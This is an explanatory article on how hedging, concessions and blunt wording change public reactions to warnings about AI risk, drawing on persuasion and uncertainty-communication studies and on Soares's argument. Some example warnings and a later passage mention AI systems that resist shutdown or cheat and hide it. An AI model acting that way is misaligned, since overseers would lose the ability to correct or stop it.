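# How Tone and Hedging Affect Public Reactions to Warnings About Technology and AI

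## Risk warnings, the reactions they get, and how researchers measure them

A risk warning is a message about a possible harm, usually meant to get people to guard against it or press someone else to act. Doctors warn about smoking, and climate scientists about emissions. Since the 2010s, a growing number of researchers, campaigners and company executives have warned about artificial intelligence (AI). The dangers they describe range from fraud and lost jobs to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of human control over the future.

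Anyone who gives such a warning has to decide how certain to sound, what evidence to mention and what to put first. Researchers in psychology and communication test the effects of these choices by showing different versions of a message to different people and comparing their reactions. Most of these experiments are about health, food, the climate or the environment, and only a few are about AI.

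### One warning in four versions

Here is a single warning about AI, worded in four ways.

| Name | Wording |
|---|---|
| Blunt warning | "AI companies are building systems that people will not be able to control, and those systems will kill a great many people." |
| Hedged warning | "AI companies are building systems that people may not be able to control, and the evidence suggests that those systems could kill a great many people." |
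| Cited warning | "AI companies are building systems that people will not be able to control, and those systems will kill a great many people. In a study published last year, AI systems kept running after researchers told them to shut down." |
| Mechanism warning | "AI companies train their systems to reach goals. A system cannot reach its goal after someone switches it off, so a capable enough system will act to stay on. People will not be able to control such systems, and they will kill a great many people." |

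The study in the cited warning is a stand-in; a real speaker would give its authors and date.

The blunt and hedged warnings differ only in their hedges, the words or phrases that lower the certainty of a claim. Hedging changes the claim as well as the tone, since "could kill" is weaker than "will kill" and easier to defend. The cited warning keeps the blunt tone and adds a piece of evidence. The mechanism warning also keeps the blunt tone, and puts an explanation of how the harm would come about before the claim that people will lose control. If readers responded better to the mechanism warning than to the hedged one, that comparison alone would not show whether the explanation, the order or the confident tone was the reason.

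The topic of a warning is separate from its tone and hedging. A speaker could warn about criminals who clone voices to rob pensioners instead of about human extinction, and could do so bluntly or with hedges. If people respond more warmly after the speaker switches from extinction to fraud, that shows something about which dangers they will discuss, but very little about the effect of tone.

### Kinds of uncertainty, and their confusing names

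A speaker can also go beyond hedging and make a concession, which means openly admitting that something is unknown, disputed or counts against their case. Three kinds of admitted uncertainty matter most in the research, and a speaker could add any of them after the blunt warning.

Knowledge-gap uncertainty is an admission that something is not yet known, as in "Nobody has a reliable way to test whether a more capable system will obey." Numerical uncertainty is a range, margin of error or probability attached to a figure, as in "I put the chance at 10 to 20 percent." People who discuss AI risk often call a personal estimate like this a p(doom). Expert disagreement is a report that experts or studies conflict, as in "Many AI researchers think this will not happen." Of the three, only expert disagreement gives the audience evidence against the claim, because it implies that informed people have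 considered the matter and reached the opposite conclusion.

Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, call these three types deficient, technical and consensus uncertainty. They add a fourth, "scientific" uncertainty, meaning that any finding may change as science advances, but only four of the 48 papers they reviewed had tested it. For at least one set of experiments, they also classify vague verbal expressions as deficient uncertainty, so a bare "may" can count as a knowledge gap even if the speaker has named none.

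"Epistemic" is the most confusing term because papers define it differently. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, use it for knowledge gaps and treat technical uncertainty separately. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019), in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, use it for any uncertainty about what is known, including numbers. A margin of error therefore counts as epistemic only in the second paper, so the two papers' conclusions about "epistemic uncertainty" are about different things. Measures of uncertainty also vary, and *The measurement of uncertainty in science communication* (2026) lists 68 of them from 58 studies.

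Another scheme, from *Theories of uncertainty communication* (Lammers, Ferrari and colleagues, 2024), sorts uncertainty by depth. Uncertainty is shallow when people can put probabilities on the possible outcomes, as with dice, medium when they can only rank the outcomes by likelihood, and deep when they can list the outcomes but not rank them. Of the 413 experimental publications in the review, 288 dealt only with shallow uncertainty. An AI catastrophe fits that category badly because people who put a probability on it cannot count past cases, as a weather forecaster can. Findings about how the public reacts to a 70 percent chance of rain may not apply to p(doom), an estimate of the probability of such a catastrophe.

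### What counts as a reaction

Suppose a researcher shows the blunt warning to a thousand people and wants to know how it went down. At least five outcomes are worth measuring:

- belief in the claim (how likely do they now think it is that AI will kill a great many people?);
- trust in the speaker;
- support for a policy, such as a law that limits the training of new systems;
- willingness to act, for instance by writing to a representative;
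- hostility, which includes anger, counterarguing (thinking up objections while reading), a feeling of being manipulated, and dismissal of the message.

These reactions can change independently. A reader can strongly dislike the speaker and still worry more than before, or admire the speaker's candour and still do nothing. A reader may also show little hostility without agreeing. Many people who word warnings carefully want receptiveness, a willingness to consider a claim whether or not one ends up agreeing.

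Iordanou, Antoniou and De Vos (2026), in *Public Trust in Science*, reviewed 124 studies and report that the field has no generally accepted definition of trust. Some researchers write about credibility and others about trustworthiness, and measures with the same name do not always capture the same thing. Researchers often divide trustworthiness into expertise (do these people know their subject?), benevolence (do they mean well by me?) and integrity (are they honest?). These parts can move in opposite directions, so a result can depend on which one a study measures. Gustafson and Rice's table includes experiments from 1995 on chemical hazards in which numerical uncertainty raised trust in the source but lowered its perceived expertise.

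### Reactance and the measurement of hostility

The main theory of why persuasion makes people angry is reactance theory. The psychologist J. W. Brehm defined reactance in 1966 as a motivation to win back a freedom that is under threat (Schumpe and Leander, 2025, *Rebels for a reason*). *When Visual Communication Backfires* (Bünzli, Dillard and colleagues, 2025) describes the theory in four steps. First, people believe they are free to choose. Second, something threatens that freedom, such as a pushy message. Third, the threat produces reactance, which shows up as anger and critical thoughts. Fourth, people try to restore the freedom, either directly, by doing what the message told them not to do, or indirectly, by criticizing the source, denying the threat or rejecting the message. Someone who reads "You must stop using chatbots before they kill us all" might respond by using a chatbot,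 or might decide that the writer isn't credible.

Questionnaires follow the same steps. The items in *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, a randomised trial with 4,013 participants, are typical. For the threat to freedom, participants rate statements such as "The message tried to manipulate me" and "The message tried to pressure me". For anger, they rate how irritated, annoyed, aggravated and angry the message makes them feel. For critical thoughts, they rate whether their thoughts while watching were mostly unfavourable, negative or bad. The reactance score is the average of the anger and thought items. Feeling manipulated therefore counts as part of the threat that causes reactance, and dismissing the message counts as one way people restore their freedom afterwards.

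Bünzli and colleagues used a more laborious method in the first of two experiments on posters that urged people to drive less. They asked 240 Swiss residents to type whatever came to mind on seeing each poster. Two of the researchers then split the answers into single thoughts, set aside feelings and irrelevant remarks, and sorted the rest into supportive, neutral and critical. They counted "I do not let anyone tell me how to travel" as critical. Participants averaged about 0.6 critical thoughts per poster. The posters in each pair had the same text but different pictures. Participants rated the threat to their freedom at 2.62 out of 5 when the man pictured looked angry and 2.07 when he looked happy. People who felt more threatened showed more reactance, and those with more reactance rated the poster as less persuasive. The persuasiveness ratings don't show whether anyone drove less.

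Schumpe and Leander point out that researchers still mostly assume that reactance is a motivation, since the questionnaires measure feelings and thoughts, not the drive behind them. A reader who finds the mechanism warning badly argued will also report critical thoughts without feeling pushed around, so a high score for critical thoughts is weak evidence of reactance unless the scores for threat and anger rise too.

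Most experiments on how to express uncertainty to the public don't measure anger or counterarguing. Gustafson and Rice reviewed 48 papers and sorted the outcomes into six categories, none of which covers either reaction: attitudes or beliefs, behavioural intentions, credibility, risk perceptions, the certainty people attribute to experts, and people's own certainty. Credibility is among the main outcomes of 24 of the papers, while "backlash" comes up in the notes on two and negative emotional reactions in the notes on one more. When a review of this kind finds that some form of uncertainty does no harm, the finding applies to belief, credibility or intentions, not to anger.

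Trust does not dominate all research on uncertainty. Lammers and colleagues counted 330 publications that measured how people perceive and understand uncertainty, 204 that measured behaviour or decisions, 68 that measured emotion, and only 37 that measured trust. Their sample leans heavily on medicine and psychology, and only 16 of the 413 publications came from science communication. Gustafson and Rice left out experiments on comprehension. Few publications in either collection measured hostility.

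### How the studies work

Experiments with random assignment are the most informative design. Heatherly, Baker and Canfield (2023), in *Don't touch that dial*, asked 500 American adults to imagine a smart thermostat that sent them notices about a change in temperature. The notices came in sixteen versions, assigned at random. They varied in whether they used "might", "has", "will" or "must", whether the new setting was within the person's usual range or two degrees below it, and whether they included the weather outside as an explanation. Because of the random assignment, people who read "must" were on average no more irritable or conservative than those who read "might", so any sizeable difference in their answers came from the notice. More authoritative wording raised reactance, as did an unwelcome temperature or a missing explanation. When the temperature was unwelcome, people who got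 the explanation showed less reactance and were more willing to accept the change.

The experiment bears most directly on warnings that tell readers what they have to do. In a notice about someone's own thermostat, "must" gives an order, and "might" softens it. A hedged warning uses "may" to make a prediction less certain, not to soften an order, so the finding that "might" did better than "must" is not good evidence for hedged warnings.

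Experiments also need a control group of people who read no warning or something unrelated. Comparing the blunt and hedged warnings shows which one worked better, and the control group shows whether either had any effect. Some researchers use fewer participants by showing each person every version, as Bünzli and colleagues did in their first experiment. But people who see an angry poster and then a happy one may guess what the researcher is testing. In their second experiment, Bünzli and colleagues showed each person only one of the two.

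Researchers often study real-world warnings, such as a film or bestseller about AI, by surveying people with the same questions before and after the event, because they can't randomly assign a country to watch or read something. If worry about AI rises after a film comes out, the film may have caused it, but so may a news story from the same week. A comparison group that did not see the film helps, though people who choose to watch a film about AI disaster were probably more worried to begin with.

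Single studies can mislead, especially small ones, so researchers combine them. A meta-analysis averages the effect sizes from different studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. For example, Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026) pooled 28 studies in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*. Gustafson and Rice used a looser method, tallying which experiments had found significant effects and in which direction, so an experiment on 78 students counted as much as one on several thousand people. Both methods can also mislead if studies that found no effect stay unpublished, and neither can provide evidence on outcomes that the original studies didn't measure.

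### What an effect size means

Researchers usually measure how much a message changed people with the effect size d, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. By convention, a d of 0.2 counts as small. Some papers report g, a similar measure. In *No evidence for causal effects of trust in science on intentions*, Wingen, Posten and Dohle (2025) gave two groups different information about scientists and then measured trust on a seven-point scale. One group averaged 5.0 and the other 4.3, with a standard deviation of about 1.45. Dividing the difference of 0.7 by 1.45 gives a d of about 0.48, and the researchers report 0.49 from the unrounded figures.

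Many effects in this field are smaller than that. Guo and colleagues, pooling studies of admitted knowledge gaps, put the gain in credibility at d = 0.09. To see what such a number amounts to, suppose that scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, with the treated group's curve shifted up by d. Pick one person at random from each group. The gap between their scores averages d, but it varies more than a single score does, by a factor of √2, because two people's individual quirks go into it. The chance that the treated person scores higher is then

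P = Φ(d / √2),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a point. For d = 0.09 the point is 0.09 / 1.414, or 0.064, and P comes to about 52.5 percent. With no effect at all it would be 50 percent. For d = 0.2 it is about 56 percent, and for 0.49 about 64 percent.

The 52.5 percent figure could result from everyone shifting slightly or a few people shifting a lot, so it does not mean that 2.5 percent of people changed their minds. A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would seldom produce one of that size, and with thousands of participants even a tiny difference can be significant.

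### When trust rises and intentions stay put

Many studies of public messages measure trust, so it matters whether trust is linked to other outcomes, such as behaviour. During the COVID-19 pandemic, surveys repeatedly found that people who trusted scientists more were also more willing to keep their distance, wash their hands, wear masks and get vaccinated. Wingen and colleagues found the same among 326 Germans in March 2021, with correlations ranging from 0.34 for hand washing to 0.58 for vaccination (0 means no link and 1 a perfect one). Many researchers and policymakers took such figures to mean that raising trust would change behaviour.

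Three experiments then tested that directly. Participants read ten real statements about COVID-19 by real scientists and learned which had turned out to be right. Eight of the ten were right in the high-trust group, compared with two in the low-trust group. Both groups saw the same scientists, and no statement concerned masks, vaccines or other protection. As intended, trust was higher in the high-trust group in all three experiments, with d between 0.47 and 0.87.

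Higher trust did not strengthen people's intentions. In the first experiment, the high-trust group was slightly less willing to wear masks (d = 0.11) and to get vaccinated (d = 0.17). The researchers suspected that reading about scientists' mistakes had frightened the low-trust group into caution, so they also measured fear in the next experiment. They found no difference in fear or in any of the four intentions. A third experiment asked about an imaginary pandemic ten years in the future, in case people had already made up their minds about the real one, and again found no difference in intentions. In the pooled data from the high-trust and low-trust groups of all three experiments (N = 3,761), the effect on trust was 0.60, while the effects on the four intentions ranged from −0.06 to 0.01 and none was distinguishable from zero. Yet among control participants who had read no statements,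 trust and intentions were still correlated, at up to 0.67. Something else, perhaps a person's general outlook, may influence both.

The experiments shifted trust for a few minutes, and trust built over years may work differently. They recorded what people said they intended to do, not what they did. The third experiment alone, with 613 people in the two groups, was too small to rule out a small effect, though the pooled result makes one unlikely.

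Trust alone may not show whether the wording of a warning about AI will lead people to act. Admitting a knowledge gap raises credibility by d = 0.09, a fraction of the shifts in trust that did not change these participants' plans. A hedged warning could therefore make its speaker a little more trusted, or a blunt one make its speaker less trusted, without changing how many people write to their representatives.

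## The case for measured warnings

People who favour measured warnings want speakers to admit what they do not know, cite their evidence, and explain how a harm would come about before describing the worst it could do. They argue that honesty requires speakers who are unsure to sound unsure. They also predict that audiences will be less hostile and more willing to listen.

Gretton and Mastroianni (2025), who both work for the Canadian government, argue in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* that health officials can usually mention uncertainty without losing trust. People follow health advice more readily when they trust its source. Officials often have to give advice while the evidence is incomplete or contradictory, so they have to mention the uncertainty if they want to be transparent. Gretton and Mastroianni recommend working out which kind of uncertainty is involved,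 presenting it where possible as a sign that the evidence is growing, and considering how the message will look in the long run. They are more cautious about mentioning expert disagreement, which audiences often take badly.

People who work on AI safety often argue for measured warnings by pointing to how much their own estimates of the risk differ. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent cannot honestly use the words of someone who puts it above 90, and may also fear that a badly designed halt to AI development would make things worse. Others worry about how warnings sound to people outside the field. Jeremy Gillen, an AI alignment researcher, points out that people constantly hear wild claims with enormous implications, from conspiracy theories to get-rich-quick schemes, and rarely have the time or expertise to evaluate them. They can easily dismiss a bare claim that AI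 will kill everyone along with the rest. A warning that gives evidence and explains how the catastrophe would happen at least includes something they can check.

### Why a measured tone might help

Reactance theory suggests that people will get less angry and counterargue less when a warning puts less pressure on their freedom to decide. Readers told that "those systems will kill a great many people" can agree or push back, while "could kill" gives them more room to make up their own minds. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it, because the thermostat experiment tested softer orders rather than softer predictions.

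A speaker can also put less pressure on the audience without weakening the claim. "I think these systems will kill a great many people" is as alarming as the blunt warning, but it presents the claim as one person's judgment, with which the audience is free to disagree. Acknowledging the audience's view may also help. In Northwestern University's *Who is persuasive* (2025), the researcher Naunov says that respectfully acknowledging another person's perspective makes them less defensive.

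Concessions may also make a speaker look honest. A campaigner who needs donations has an obvious motive to exaggerate, but that motive doesn't explain why they would volunteer something that weakens their case. A listener who hears such a concession has some reason to think the campaigner is saying what they believe. Gretton and Mastroianni cite a 2021 experiment by Steijaert and colleagues that fits this account. When scientists communicated uncertainty, people trusted them more and were more willing to donate, because they saw the scientists as less biased.

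Answering an objection should help for a different reason, provided the answer is good. A reader who doubts the blunt warning may silently object that engineers can always shut the system down. A writer who raises that objection and explains why a capable system might prevent a shutdown has dealt with the reader's best argument. A reader who had never thought of the objection sees it together with the reply, and is better prepared when a critic raises it later.

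The last proposed benefit of measured warnings is that they limit the loss of trust if the facts change. Gretton and Mastroianni describe an experiment by Batteux and colleagues in which people read a government representative's statement about how well a COVID-19 vaccine worked, then learned that it worked less well than the statement had implied. Trust in the representative generally fell, but it fell less among people who had first read a statement that included uncertainty. A campaigner who predicts that AI systems will escape human control within two years runs the same risk of losing trust if the prediction proves wrong.

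A bare "may" might prepare people poorly for bad news, though. Other studies suggest that a number, even an uncertain one, prepares them better than a word such as "unlikely". Gretton and Mastroianni also know of no research on how people react to hearing uncertain messages repeatedly, as anyone who follows the debate about AI does.

### Receptive language between people who disagree

The closest evidence on hostility concerns conversational receptiveness, which means wording a disagreement so that it shows thoughtful engagement with the other person's view. *Conversational receptiveness* (Yeomans, Minson and colleagues, 2020) describes an algorithm that detects it in text. When government executives discussed contentious policies, those whom the algorithm and their partners rated as more receptive came across as better teammates and advisers. The executives' ratings of their own receptiveness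 did not predict how they came across. Wikipedia editors who wrote more receptive posts received fewer personal attacks from editors who disagreed with them.

A personal attack is one of the clearest signs of hostility in a text. But the editors chose their own writing styles, and those who write receptively may also choose less heated disputes.

A follow-up, *Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict*, covers 17,184 people and includes randomised experiments. The researchers first rebuilt the algorithm with more data, using 2,860 short replies to someone who disagreed with the writer about either confrontations between police and minority suspects or how universities handle accusations of sexual assault. Another 5,454 people, who disagreed with the writers, rated how receptive the replies were, and the algorithm learned which kinds of phrase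 went with high ratings. Given two replies, a rater ranked them in the same order as the other raters only 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and the algorithm did equally well.

The table gives the weight the algorithm put on each kind of phrase and how often writers used it. The last column is the product of the two, which the researchers define as the phrase's importance.

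| Kind of phrase | Example | Weight | Uses per 100 words | Weight × uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | "I agree" | 0.263 | 1.02 | 0.268 |
| Negation | "would not" | −0.071 | 1.80 | −0.128 |
| Acknowledgment | "I understand" | 0.255 | 0.47 | 0.120 |
| Positive emotion | "great" | 0.029 | 3.23 | 0.094 |
| Hedge | "perhaps" | 0.037 | 1.97 | 0.073 |
| Subjectivity | "I think" | 0.047 | 0.76 | 0.036 |
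| Negative emotion | "terrible" | −0.006 | 4.45 | −0.027 |
| Limiting adverb | "simply" | −0.053 | 0.39 | −0.021 |
| Disagreement | "I don't agree" | −0.023 | 0.16 | −0.004 |
| Reasoning | "because" | −0.004 | 0.33 | −0.001 |

Hedges rank fifth out of ten, mainly because people use them so often. The algorithm gives a phrase of agreement about seven times the weight of a hedge. Reasoning words make almost no difference, so explaining a mechanism would not by itself make a warning sound more receptive.

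To test whether receptive language affects the person who reads it, the researchers asked 729 American liberals and conservatives to reply to a text by someone from the opposite side. About half first had a short lesson in four kinds of receptive phrase, and the rest read about a newly discovered species of fish. Then 2,328 people who shared the politics of the original text's author, and who knew nothing about the lesson, read the exchange, wrote back to the person who had replied and rated that person.

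The rating combined how trustworthy, reasonable and likeable the writer seemed with how much the reader wanted to interact with them again. Trained writers averaged 3.07 out of 5 and untrained writers 2.52, a gap of about half a standard deviation. By the formula in the previous section, a reader of a trained writer would give a higher rating than a reader of an untrained writer about 64 percent of the time. Opinions of the writer's political side as a whole barely changed, from 2.17 to 2.25.

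The replies also became more receptive (d = 0.31). The researchers found no sign in any of their studies that hedging and conceding led opponents to argue more dogmatically, which was a serious concern because someone who does so may look unsure of their position. In an earlier set of online chats between 119 pairs of government executives, the partner who began as more receptive hardly changed over five rounds, while the other became more receptive.

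The researchers estimated how much each kind of phrase contributed to the writers' better ratings. Agreement accounted for 27 percent of the improvement, acknowledgment for 12.5, fewer negative emotion words for 11, fewer negations for 9, and hedges for 1. Hedges accounted for a larger share in a later experiment, where 2,337 new readers rated the people who had replied to the trained writers. The improvement there was much smaller, with hedges accounting for 8 percent of it and phrases such as "I think" for 21. The researchers call these analyses exploratory, and no group learned only to hedge, because the lesson covered several kinds of phrase. The evidence that "may" and "might" calm people down is therefore one of the weakest parts of this research.

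Minson has also tried the method on a public danger. She told Civic Science Fellows that COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy was largely about "trust, fear, and how we talk to each other about risk". *Beyond persuasion* (Minson, Hagmann and Luo, 2023) reports five experiments in which vaccine supporters wrote or talked to hesitant people, some in live 15-minute conversations. Supporters trained in receptiveness seemed more reasonable and trustworthy than untrained ones, and hesitant people were more interested in hearing their views on other topics. The trained supporters were no more or less persuasive than supporters told to be as persuasive as possible. In one experiment, willingness to discuss vaccines rose by 50 percent when participants had learned the technique and knew the other person had too.

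A related technique, empathetic refutational interviewing, pairs sympathy for a patient's reasons with a rebuttal of the misleading arguments behind them. Medical Xpress (2024) reports a similar pattern. About 64 percent of people who had the interview said they were more open to continuing to talk with a health professional, while about 12 percent became more willing to get vaccinated than people who had received only facts. Yeomans and colleagues did find that readers rated receptive messages as more persuasive, but it is easier to rate a message as persuasive than to change one's mind about a vaccine.

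Few of these studies measured anger or counterarguing directly, as a reactance questionnaire would. *Spoken disagreement is more constructive than written disagreement* comes closer by measuring perceived conflict. More receptive language was weakly correlated with less perceived conflict (a standardised coefficient of −0.09), even after the researchers controlled for length, politeness and how positive the words were.

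### Objections, answered and unanswered

A two-sided message raises objections to its own case, and a one-sided message ignores them. O'Keefe (2002), in *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct*, summarises his 1999 meta-analysis of experiments that compared the two. Messages that raised objections and answered them were more persuasive than one-sided messages, with a correlation r of 0.08 across 42 studies. Messages that raised objections and left them standing were less persuasive than one-sided messages, with an r of −0.05 across 65 studies. The conversion to d is

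d = 2r / √(1 − r²),

which gives 0.16 for answered objections and −0.10 for unanswered ones. Allen, Hale and colleagues (1990), in *Testing a model of message sidedness*, had found the same order with 17 different messages, in an experiment designed to check a still earlier meta-analysis.

These results count against the simplest version of the honesty argument, which implies that mentioning an objection should help at least a little even if the speaker doesn't answer it. O'Keefe's meta-analysis also found that, outside advertising, speakers who answered objections gained credibility, while those who left them unanswered were no more credible than speakers who had never mentioned them. So conceding an objection without answering it seems to have added no credibility, and it gave the audience a reason to disagree.

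Based on this evidence, adding "Many AI researchers think this will not happen" to the blunt warning would probably make it slightly less persuasive if the speaker stops there. The addition may make the warning more persuasive if the speaker continues, "but they are relying on safety tests that a capable system could learn to pass." Admitting a knowledge gap may be a safer concession, because a statement such as "Nobody has a reliable way to test whether a more capable system will obey" also gives people a reason to worry. However, the two-sided experiments did not test such admissions separately.

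A speaker also cannot count on any one choice to make a message more persuasive every time. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 such choices, including whether to tell a story and how strongly to present a threat. The average effects were small, with a median r of about 0.10.

They also calculated prediction intervals, which show where the result of the next study will probably fall, whereas confidence intervals show where the average effect probably lies. The prediction intervals included both positive and negative values, so the option that works better on average will sometimes work worse. Persuasive messages can still be useful, because two versions of a message can differ very little when both work well.

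### From one opponent to a mass audience

The two-sided studies are fairly close to public warnings because they tested messages for an audience. The receptiveness studies are further away, since almost everything in them was part of an exchange between two people, and an author who warns millions of readers about AI is not replying to any of them.

Some of the results should carry over anyway. The people who rated the trained writers were reading replies to a stranger on the raters' own side, much as the public might read an interview with a campaigner. The researchers also repeated the experiment with 1,787 people who rated the writers without writing back. Trained writers again got higher ratings, 3.28 against 2.74, so the improvement does not depend on taking part in the exchange.

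The content of receptive language carries over less well. Agreement and acknowledgment accounted for most of the effect, and both require an opposing view. A campaigner who addresses a whole country doesn't know what each reader thinks. Many readers will have no settled opinion about AI, whereas the participants had a political side and were reading someone from the other one. A speaker can still guess the main objections and acknowledge those ("I understand why this sounds like science fiction"), which begins to look like a two-sided message. Otherwise the speaker is left with hedges, "I think", and fewer negations and negative words. Minson's advice, in an article carried by Medical Xpress (2023), includes avoiding words such as "no" and "won't", which makes it hard to warn people that they will not be able to control something.

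The 50 percent rise in willingness to talk about vaccines applies only to private conversation, since both people had to know the technique. According to slides from Harvard Kennedy School, people who try to sound more receptive without training become polite and formal instead of engaging with the other view. A campaigner who softens a warning by making it more formal may be making the same mistake.

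### Do people ignore hedged warnings?

Critics say people ignore measured warnings. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues that listeners treat a concern as shameful when the speaker does (see the next section). Persuasion research supports part of the objection. O'Keefe pooled 17 studies and found that messages were more persuasive when they stated their conclusion outright than when they left the audience to infer it (r = 0.10). In another 18 studies, specific conclusions were more persuasive than general ones by about the same margin. Explicit conclusions worked as well on people who opposed the speaker's view as on people who shared it. Someone who lists the open questions about AI and leaves readers to draw the conclusion will probably persuade fewer of them.

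A speaker can be uncertain about a danger and definite about what to do. "These systems may escape human control, and governments should stop companies from training them until someone can show that they won't" hedges the danger but makes a specific demand. The same research also gives some support to explaining how a harm would happen and naming sources, as measured speakers want to do. Messages that spelled out their supporting arguments did better than less complete ones (r = 0.14, 18 studies), and naming sources helped by a smaller margin. None of these comparisons varied hedging, so they cannot show whether "may" weakens an otherwise equally clear sentence.

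We also learn little from persuasion experiments about whether people would choose to read a warning, because the researchers put it in front of them. Outside the laboratory, a hedged warning has to compete with other news, and an editor may pass over "could pose serious risks" for something more dramatic. A measured warning could persuade people who read both versions more than a blunt one does, and still have less effect on the public.

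Readers who fully believe a hedged warning will also worry less than readers who fully believe a blunt one, because the hedged warning claims less. If the speaker puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent, that is the right result, and a blunt warning would mislead. But a speaker who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain and says "could" to avoid sounding extreme misrepresents their own view.

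## The case for blunt warnings

Soares thinks that many people who warn about AI misrepresent their own views in this way, and that this does harm. He is president of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he urges people who fear AI to say what they believe "loudly and often", even if they work in policy. He wrote the post a few months before his book came out, and he ends it by asking readers to order a copy.

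### Embarrassment, insincerity and readiness

His first claim is that listeners notice whether a speaker is embarrassed and tend to copy the attitude. If the speaker acts ashamed of believing that AI will kill everyone, listeners treat the belief as shameful. They are more likely to take the danger seriously if the speaker treats it as a plain and serious threat.

Soares illustrates this with a dinner at which he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. They toned down their warnings anyway, and the boldest was that future AIs might help Iran work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger worry, that self-improving AI could wipe people out and that the process could start in as little as three years.

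Soares also argues that a mild demand makes a warning look insincere. His example is SB 1047, a California bill that he says more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The legislature passed it and the governor vetoed it. Soares had advised the drafters to be explicit about extinction and to ask for strong regulation. After the veto, a friend who had helped write the bill concluded that it had been slightly too controversial and that a weaker version might have become law.

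Soares drew the opposite lesson from what national politicians were saying. Senator Ted Cruz said that regulation would put the United States behind China, and J.D. Vance said that it would protect existing companies from new competitors. Both were discussing ordinary regulation of an ordinary industry, not extinction. Soares thinks the bill had invited that response, since people who expected everyone to die would be unlikely to ask for annual reports. "People can often tell when you're being fishy," he writes. Supporters of measured warnings expect concessions to make a speaker look honest, but Soares expects a modest request to make the speaker look dishonest, because listeners infer what a speaker believes from what the speaker asks for.

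Finally, he claims that audiences are ready for blunt warnings. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* does not soften its thesis, and early readers praised it much more warmly than he had expected.

### Blunt content and a polite manner

Soares explains in a footnote that by cowardice he means "the content, not the tone or demeanor", so his call for courage doesn't recommend a particular tone of voice. He accepts that speakers who seem arrogant or overconfident can annoy people and cause a backlash. In another footnote, he writes that courage is fully compatible with telling a senator that he doesn't have to agree, and offering to explain the reasons whenever the senator likes.

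This narrows the dispute considerably. Soares objects when people who fear extinction talk about bioweapons instead because they expect a better reception, and when hedges make a danger sound smaller than the speaker thinks it is. In his replies to readers, he approves of "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death." He disapproves when speakers who believe the danger is substantial tell people that AI deserves attention even if they consider a catastrophe very unlikely. One reader noticed that the approved examples all stated the speaker's own view and left the listener free to disagree, while the disapproved ones pressed the listener to agree. The approved wording also fits reactance theory and the research on receptive language, in which "I think" counted in a writer's favour.

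Bluntness in this sense depends on what the speaker believes. Another reader, who rejects the claim in the book's title, pointed out that someone can say just as plainly that AI poses a real existential threat and that society should do more about it. So a person who puts the risk at 25 percent can also be blunt. Soares complains that people who have spent years arguing over whether the risk is 25 or 90 percent continue that argument when an official asks them a question. They convey doubt about the number and forget to mention that they consider the whole enterprise reckless.

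One reader with an estimate near 25 percent disagreed. This reader wrote that a movement to stop AI could make things worse, so "this is ridiculous and should stop" would be a dishonest slogan without details of how to stop. The reader drew a comparison to Iranian leftists who argued confidently, and in a sense correctly, that the Shah's regime had to end. Someone else replied that such caution has its own downside, because people who wish the race would stop end up telling outsiders that stopping is naive.

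A reader called Buck argued that speakers shouldn't act as if a belief were obvious when the audience doesn't find it obvious, because listeners will wonder whether the speaker thinks they're idiots or is an ideologue. Listeners also lose the natural opening to say "actually that's not obvious, why do you think that?" Buck had made this mistake in a talk, hoping the audience would object but not signalling that objections were welcome. Soares agreed that nobody should condescend, or pretend to find something obvious.

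A few readers wanted to go much further and publicly shame people who work at AI companies as evil. Others replied that this would cut off communication with anyone who might change their mind. Soares's argument does little to support such shaming, since he asks people to name the danger and his footnote warns them about how they come across.

### How much the endorsements prove

Soares is fairly open about how he gathered his evidence. He and his co-author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, sent unsolicited emails to celebrities and got few replies. Most people who work in AI declined to comment, as did most elected officials, though some officials praised the book in private. He had much more success with people he could reach through a distant acquaintance, such as the economist Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry. He tried to keep a table of every approach, but it "quickly devolved into chaos".

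The best evidence comes from national security professionals, because for them he says how many people were asked. He thinks they approached seven. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement, and the seventh said they had no time. That is an impressive rate, but the sample is small and the writers chose whom to ask.

The larger problem is that a missing endorsement is hard to interpret. People who thought the book foolish would mostly have declined to comment, but so would busy or nervous people. A blurb can also recommend a book as important without accepting its conclusion. Someone on the book's side reasonably replied that the endorsements would be surprising even if they were the best of a very large number. They do show that some eminent people will publicly praise a blunt warning, but not how an average reader reacts or whether the same people would have liked a more hedged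 book better.

The veto of SB 1047 is even weaker evidence, and Soares concedes that he and his friend each read it as confirming what they already thought. One critic argued that a stronger bill would have been easier to attack, and asked who would have switched from opposing it to supporting it. Soares replied that he remembered telling the drafters that a blunter bill was less likely to pass but would do more for the public conversation, though he admitted his memory might be biased in his favor. If he remembers correctly, he and his friend were partly pursuing different goals.

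The same critic thought that politicians had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had improved. Soares answered that congressional staff had received him well since the summer of 2023. He added that stories of AI systems cheating and hiding it, or avoiding shutdown, had mattered at least as much as advances in capability. This supports citing concrete incidents in warnings as much as it supports making them blunt.

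A campaigner who had spent about a year at PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, had expected to recruit people through other grievances and persuade them about extinction risk later. But when PauseAI got its material shared with a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI, nobody took it up. Campaigns on copyright also got little attention. The campaigner now wants the group to lead with extinction risk in everything it does. This is one organisation's experience and concerns the topic of a warning, so it is weak evidence about whether the wording should be confident.

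### Why confident speakers are believed

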